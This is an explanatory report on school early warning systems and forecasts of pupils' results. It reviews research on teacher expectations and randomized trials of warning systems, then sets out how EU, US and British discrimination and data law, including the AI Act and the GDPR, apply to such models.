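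Jussim estimates that two thirds to three quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement comes from teachers being right about pupils, and the rest from self-fulfilling prophecies. When the same teachers award the marks, accuracy accounts for only about half of the link, because biased marking adds to it. Errors in teachers' forecasts, which the studies of English exam grades measured, can therefore enter the school record that a model uses the next year.

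Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of this research. They concluded that the effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to build up, but may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. According to Jussim, some of the largest effects on record occurred among African American pupils, pupils from poorer families and pupils with a history of low achievement.

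Early warning systems flag these pupils most often, so the reassuring average may not apply to them. New teachers can also see the label each year, which would give any effect more chance to build up than that of an ordinary first impression.

The average may not apply to risk labels for two more reasons. First, Jussim notes that diagnoses such as ADHD often strongly influence teachers' expectations, presumably because they seem scientific, and a computer's risk score may carry similar authority. Second, almost all the experiments gave teachers good news about pupils, because it would be unethical to deliberately tell teachers that healthy, capable children will fail. Jussim thinks the best evidence indicates that high expectations help more than low ones harm, but the evidence on low expectations comes from ordinary classrooms, where researchers can't control which pupils are subject to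 them.

### Early warning systems in 73 high schools

Unlike the Pygmalion experiments, trials of early warning systems test the effect of true information combined with staff meetings and offers of help.

In the largest of these trials, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017, *Getting students on track for graduation*) randomly chose 37 of 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in 2014-15. The other 36 kept their usual methods for a year. The 73 schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year. Staff in the EWIMS schools were supposed to form a team, review which pupils the system had flagged as at risk, assign help and check whether it worked. The flags were based on attendance, suspensions, marks and credits, not on social or psychological features (REL Midwest, *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring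 System*).

| After one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had average marks of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Had been suspended | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

Average marks were also slightly higher in the EWIMS schools (2.98 against 2.87 on the American four-point scale), a statistically significant difference.

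Later summaries make the result sound weaker or stronger. Perdomo and colleagues mention the small fall in absence but report no effects on the other outcomes, omitting the fall in failed courses. Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programmes, highlights an effect of 0.23 on chronic absence, which is the same four-point difference on another scale.

It is not clear how EWIMS achieved this. Nearly all the schools using it carried out little of the programme. They did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help than the other schools did. Staff may have directed the same help to pupils who needed it more. Or staff who knew the programme was tracking absences and failed courses may have become more careful about recording an absence or more reluctant to fail a pupil. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the trial relied on the schools' own records and had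 no outside test.

The fall in failed courses did not reduce the number of pupils short of credits, perhaps because many of those who avoided a failure had enough credits anyway. Faria and colleagues also warn that nobody knows whether improving these indicators improves graduation. Poor attendance predicts dropping out partly because both can have the same cause, such as a job or an illness in the family. A phone call may get a pupil to school without removing that cause.

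### A half-time coach in 41 schools

*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a model with more staff. The study randomly assigned 20 of 41 high schools to receive a half-time coach. The coach identified ninth-graders with poor attendance, bad behaviour or failed courses and led a team to help them. The schools were in Alabama, according to the plan in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012). A later review by the institute puts the cost of the coach and outside support at about $44,000 per school each year.

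The researchers named two main outcomes before the trial, the attendance rate and the share of course credits pupils earned. The coaches had no statistically significant effect on either. Pupils in schools with coaches were less likely to be chronically absent, but this was a secondary outcome.

The effect on absence reported in Davis and Mac Iver's (2022) *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* is uncertain. In the raw data, 16.5% of pupils in the schools with coaches were chronically absent, against 16.6% in the others. After the researchers adjusted for earlier attendance, pupils' backgrounds and the way they had paired the schools, the odds of chronic absence were about 19% lower with a coach, roughly equivalent to a fall from 16.6% to 14%. Such adjustments are normal and can correct for chance differences between the groups, but here almost the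 whole effect comes from the adjustment, even though the researchers had found the two groups of schools similar at the start.

Among pupils with a coach, 70.2% failed no courses, compared with 73.3% of those without one, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. This result does not support the fall in course failure that Faria and colleagues found.

The results may be weak partly because the schools without coaches were doing similar things. Every school had access to the state's warning data, and advice on helping ninth-graders was already widespread. Both trials therefore compare a more organised system with a less organised one, so they can't show what would happen in a school with no flags.

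Another reason is that staff found it easier to look at data than to act on them. Of the coaches in the 20 schools, 18 met the researchers' standard for examining data weekly and 15 met it for talking with pupils. Only 9 met it for holding a team meeting every two weeks, and 8 for talking with parents. Where coaches did more, attendance and marks were better. That may be because the programme works when staff carry it out, or because meetings are easier to hold in well-run schools, which also have better attendance.

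Education Week (2024) reports Davis's view that warning systems make a difference only when coaches actively help teachers use the data. This is plausible, but her own trial provided coaches and found no significant effect on its main outcomes.

WSIPP's *Early warning systems for attendance*, a review by Washington State's public policy institute, combines these two trials with a study of alerts in Florida. None of the four average effects it calculates is statistically significant at the 5% level. It estimates that a system costs $162 per pupil and brings $64 in benefits. The $64 counts only the benefits of better attendance, so it would be higher if a later study showed that more pupils graduate.

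### Who benefits from an alert

The Florida study compared pupils who had just enough absences to trigger an alert with those who had just too few. The Wisconsin study used the same method, which left the effect of the red label uncertain. In Pasco County, the school district marked pupils "at risk" when their absences passed a moderate threshold and "off track" when they passed a chronic one. The alert prompted teachers and social workers to contact the family. The Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* reports that the researcher, Canbolat, found no overall effect on attendance at either threshold. But an alert at the "off track" threshold reduced chronic absence among better-off pupils from 5.9% to 4.0%, while poorer pupils did not benefit.

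If this result is right, an alert can widen the gap between rich and poor pupils even when the same absences trigger it for both. A parent with a car and regular working hours can act on a call from school more easily than one who works nights and has no way to get the child there. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief on the study, concludes that a warning system may not be enough for disadvantaged pupils and stresses efforts beyond the school.

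The result for better-off pupils may also be luck. Two thresholds and two income groups give four comparisons. If alerts had no effect, there would still be a nearly one in five chance that at least one looked significant, assuming the four are independent. The finding needs to be repeated in another district before anyone relies on it.

### Whether staff follow the score

A forecast can affect a pupil through staff only if staff pay attention to it. The trials in the Midwest and Alabama do not isolate staff's response to the forecast, because the schools received a whole programme and staff could see the attendance and marks behind each flag. More direct evidence comes from university admissions, where expert readers assess applicants they do not know.

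Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models from the same features but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate, yet they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officer would see. Neither model was known to be inferior, so this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving anyone a worse score.

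Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officers saw the more favourable score, even when the two scores were far apart. The officers seem to have treated the score as one piece of information among many.

This is encouraging, but a score could have more influence in a school. The officers' job was to weigh essays, recommendation letters and academic records, whereas a ninth-grade teacher with 120 new pupils may see a red label and little else. She also makes hundreds of small decisions, such as whom to call on, without stopping to justify them. And the experiment compared one score with another, so it can't show whether having a score at all changed the decisions.

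Lee and colleagues review mixed evidence from other fields on whether human judgement makes decisions based on risk scores fairer. At a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, staff who used their own judgement alongside a risk score reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode recommendations based on a risk score to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In an advising programme at Georgia State University, advisers plausibly based about two thirds of their interventions on information that did not come from the algorithm. Human judgement can therefore correct an unfair score or make its effects worse, so a school can't assume that keeping a teacher in charge will prevent unfair decisions.

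### Separating the label from the help

The Pygmalion experiments used false, favourable labels to change what teachers believed about pupils, and offered no extra help. The trials of early warning systems combined true warnings with help. None of these studies randomly varied whether teachers saw an unfavourable forecast while keeping the help the same, and none compared pupils who were told their own score with pupils who were not. The trials also did not report separate results for pupils who were flagged but would have succeeded anyway, who stand to gain least from help and may be harmed most by a label.

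A school system could test this without withholding help from anyone. It could offer every flagged pupil the same tutoring and randomly choose whether the pupil's teachers see the flag or only the counsellor does. If pupils did worse when their teachers could see the flag, low expectations would be a likely reason, though teachers might also have told the pupils about it. An exam marked by outsiders would show whether those pupils had learned less or had only been given lower marks. Researchers could study how teachers respond to the score itself by copying the admissions experiment and randomly choosing between two equally accurate models.

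Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of flagged pupils fail when only the counsellor sees the flag, and 34% fail when teachers see it too. Researchers would need about 2,100 flagged pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the system flags 11% of pupils, as Wisconsin's did, they would have to draw each group from about 19,000 pupils, roughly as many as in each half of the Midwestern trial. They would need more if they assigned whole schools instead of individual pupils. A state with a central dashboard could run this trial, because it already controls who can see each score.

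## What discrimination and data law say

Whether a label helps or harms a pupil also matters in law, because discrimination means worse treatment, and it is hard to argue that a pupil offered free tutoring has been treated worse. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a machine-learning forecast of pupils' results discriminates. Lawyers have to rely on general rules on discrimination and personal data, the European Union's AI Act, and cases on other subjects, including school tests and electricity meters.

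### Two models, two kinds of discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without justification.

Suppose a school uses a model that takes account of ethnicity as well as marks, and puts every pupil with a forecast below 75% in a lower track. The model gives a Roma girl a 72% chance of passing and a non-Roma classmate with an identical record 78%. The girl is put in the lower track because she is Roma, which is direct discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans this in schools, even if the forecasts are accurate. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly strict view of sex in 2011, when it struck down a rule that let insurers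 charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics supported the difference.

If a low forecast led to tutoring instead, the classmate would be the one with a complaint. EU and British law allow some such measures as "positive action" to make up for a group's disadvantages. American courts apply the same strict test whichever group benefits.

A second school's model uses only discipline records and postcode. It treats pupils with the same record and postcode alike, so there is usually no direct discrimination. But if it sends Roma pupils to the lower track far more often than other pupils, the school must show that the model is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Accuracy counts here, as does evidence on whether the school needs each feature. In most tests on stored records, background data added little to models that already used marks, so a school that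 has marks would struggle to show that it needs postcodes.

Using a proxy can also be direct discrimination. In 2015 the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that installed its meters six metres up in a mainly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it because most of the residents were Roma. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. The same would presumably apply to a school that chose a postcode feature because of who lives there.

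The closest European case to a school forecast is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. In the city of Ostrava, about half of Roma pupils were in special schools for children with learning difficulties, compared with under 2% of other pupils. Officials had relied on psychological tests that were the same for every child. The court found indirect discrimination without proof of intent. It thought the tests might be biased against Roma children and held that they could not justify the difference. A school that relies on a questionnaire without checking that it measures the same thing in every group could face the same argument.

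A court would have to decide whether unequal false-alarm rates or unequal calibration had put pupils at a disadvantage, because none of these laws defines discrimination by an error rate.

Discrimination law gives little or no protection to many of the characteristics these models use. Neither British equality law nor American federal civil rights law protects pupils from discrimination for being poor. The EU's directive on age discrimination covers work and vocational training but not ordinary schooling, and Britain's Equality Act excludes age from its rules for schools. The American Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers schools that take federal money, but it allows age distinctions that a programme needs for its normal operation. Ruth, who is overage for her grade, would probably have a stronger case if she argued that the overage flag disproportionately affects pupils of her race or disabled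 pupils.

### What remains of the American rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any programme that gets federal money, which includes almost all public schools. A school that uses race as a feature must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason for using race and a use narrowly tailored to that reason. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it largely ended affirmative action in college admissions. A school would probably fail the test if its model could forecast almost as well without race. The test for sex, the feature that Nevada's officials disputed, is somewhat easier to meet.

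Federal protection against discrimination by the model that uses discipline records and postcode has shrunk sharply. The first Title VI regulations, in 1964, covered the discriminatory "effect" of a school's methods as well as its intentions. In *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal appeals court applied this effects rule, along with disability law, against California's use of IQ tests to place children in special classes. Black children were about 9% of the state's pupils but 27% of those in the classes, and the state had not shown that the tests were valid for placing them. The court overturned a finding that the state had discriminated on purpose, so the Title VI ruling depended on the effects rule.

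In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue under that rule, which left enforcement to the government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop disparate-impact liability wherever they legally could. The Department of Justice (2025) removed such liability from its Title VI regulations that December, and the Department of Education (2026) followed with a rule that took effect on 24 July 2026. The Education Department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination.

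The government's main legal argument is that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court said in *Sandoval*. It also argues that the effects rule pushed schools to treat pupils differently by race to even out the numbers. The Department of Education said in its announcement that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation. That claim is doubtful. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, that the office had looked at gaps in school discipline and in some cases found no unjustified impact.

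The new rule may not last. The department issued it without first asking for public comments, which critics say was improper. In *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) thought a legal challenge was likely.

The change may affect what schools do more than the number of cases. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the effects rule since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". But Ray Li, a former lawyer in the education department's civil rights office, told Walsh and Sawchuk that districts wrote their policies with the rule in mind even when nobody was enforcing it. A district buying a forecasting tool now has a much weaker federal reason to ask about its error rates by race.

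A pupil who thinks a proxy has harmed her now has to prove intent to win under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that intent means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. In 2021, Wisconsin's officials had an analysis showing much higher false alarm rates for Black pupils, and they kept using the model for two more years. On its own, that would not prove intent. Under the Justice Department's rule, unequal results still count as evidence, but a claimant needs something more, such as emails or an unexplained departure from normal procedure. Intent is especially hard to prove with machine learning, since a model can put weight on postcode without anyone deciding that it should. The claim would be strongest if staff had removed race and then looked for a feature to replace it.

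The intent rule can also work against attempts to help. In July 2025 the Attorney General warned recipients of federal money about "unlawful proxies", neutral criteria chosen as substitutes for race or sex. Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025), in *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, point out that the government must prove intent in these cases too. Federal officials now have a clearer case against a district that adds postcode to get tutoring to more Black pupils than against one whose postcode feature happens to put them in lower tracks, because only the first district has that intent.

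State law fills part of the gap. Illinois, for instance, lets people sue public bodies over discriminatory effects. But a pupil's protection now depends much more on which state she lives in.

### The AI Act's list for schools

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". The current text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lists four uses in education:

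- deciding admission, or assigning people to schools and colleges
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or be able to access
- detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this list. They do not mention early warning systems or dropout forecasts. The table applies the list and the draft guidelines to kinds of forecast that schools and states have used, as if each were used in the EU.

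| Use of the model | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Awarding final grades | Yes | It evaluates learning outcomes |
| Placing pupils in tracks or course levels | Yes | It assesses the level of education they will receive |
| Flagging pupils so that teachers can help them | Unclear, probably not | It resembles the learning analytics that the draft leaves out |
| Choosing a pupil's next exercise | Not according to the draft | It supports learning without leading to a final grade |
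| Sharing out money between schools | Probably not | It neither grades nor places a pupil |

Whether an early warning system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on how the school uses its labels. If the school also uses a red label to decide who may take advanced mathematics, the system is high-risk because it assesses the level of education a pupil can access. This is true even if a teacher has the final say, because the European Commission classes a system by its intended purpose.

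Profiling children, that is, using their personal data to predict things about them, does not by itself make an early warning system high-risk under the Act. The Act's rule on profiling only removes an exemption for systems already on the high-risk list. A listed system can normally be exempt if it does a minor task, such as sorting files, but not if it profiles people.

The draft guidelines limit the evaluation of learning outcomes to assessments that count towards a final decision, which leaves out software that adjusts exercises to the pupil. But the Act expressly includes outcomes used to steer the learning process, and such software uses outcomes in this way. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act more broadly. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

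The Act may not cover some simple tools, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It probably does not cover Balfanz's four warning signs, and it may not cover England's 2020 grading formula either, although that formula affected pupils far more than most early warning systems do.

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Using AI to infer boredom from a pupil's face on camera is therefore illegal. A questionnaire about anxiety is probably still allowed, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply that limit to the ban. Self-control and grit are not emotions, so the ban does not cover them either way. The distinction seems odd from a pupil's point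 of view, since the school can still hold a score for her anxiety, although she does choose her answers to a questionnaire.

The high-risk duties include checking training data for bias, documenting the system and designing it so that people can oversee it. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the education list. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether refitting a model every year, as Wisconsin did, would count as a significant change.

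### Automated decisions and sensitive data

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for explicit consent, for contracts and for laws that include safeguards. The preamble, which is not binding, adds that such decisions should not concern children.

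In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it. So even if a counsellor reads a risk score and decides for herself whom to call, the score may count as an automated decision if she relies on it heavily. If a school moves nearly every pupil labelled red to a lower track, having a deputy head sign off the moves is unlikely to protect it legally.

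The GDPR also restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex, age or family income. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to data that reveal such facts indirectly, so home language might sometimes qualify. Answers about depression or anxiety symptoms are probably health data, while a self-control score usually isn't. Consent is a weak legal basis for collecting any of these data in a school. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a school authority for using face recognition to record attendance, and found the pupils' consent invalid because they depended on the school.

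American data law is looser and includes no general federal right to refuse an automated decision. Parents can still inspect their child's school records and ask for corrections, and federal law gives them some control over surveys about mental health or family income.

Restricting sensitive data also makes it harder to audit a model for bias, so the AI Act now contains an exception. Article 4a of the amended Act allows the maker of a high-risk system to use special categories of data if that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data would do. In 2026, the European Union extended this permission to schools that use such systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems. The Act does not oblige these newly covered groups to look for bias, so a school with an early warning system outside the high-risk list may audit it by ethnicity but does not have to under this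 rule.

The conditions may also prevent useful audits. Other parties must not have access to the data, but a reliable error rate for a small group often requires records from many schools. The auditor must also delete the data once the bias is corrected or the permitted storage period ends. Graduation outcomes for thirteen-year-olds may not be known for five years, so auditing those forecasts is possible only if the storage period is that long. These conditions don't apply to audits by sex, age or free school meals, so schools may check those groups first and check ethnicity later or never.

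### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination in British schools, and the results for the two models are much the same as in the EU. The Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *Essop v Home Office* makes opaque models easier to challenge for indirect discrimination. Ethnic-minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The court held that they did not have to explain the difference. A pupil could likewise show that a model puts her group at a disadvantage without identifying which feature causes it, and the school would then have to justify using the model.

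Public bodies in Britain must also consider how their policies affect equality before anyone complains. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by not checking whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy about details of the software did not excuse the police. An education authority that bought a risk score as secret as Nevada's would be in a similar position. The duty requires the authority to make a proper check, but not to take any particular action if it finds a gap.

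British law on automated decisions is now looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as people can get an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. Strict limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data. A school could therefore automate a decision that relies on marks and postcode more easily than one that relies on ethnicity or health.

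### Decisions about calculated grades

Regulators came closest to ruling on a forecast of pupils' results in August 2020, when the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner pointed out that the law restricted automated decisions. The Commissioner also reported Ofqual's position that its grades were not automated, because teachers and exam board staff took part. That position is hard to accept in a case like Daniel's, in the invented class, because his teachers ranked him but could not change the C that the formula gave him. Campaigners and pupils had begun legal action, but the government withdrew the calculated grades before any court could rule.

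In the same month, Norway's data protection authority gave the organisation behind the International Baccalaureate, an international school diploma, preliminary notice that it intended to order corrections to that year's grades. The International Baccalaureate exams had also been cancelled, and the grades depended partly on how earlier pupils at each school had done. The authority considered this method unfair to individual pupils and the grades it produced inaccurate. The authority based the notice on the GDPR's general requirements of fairness and accuracy, which also apply to early warning scores.
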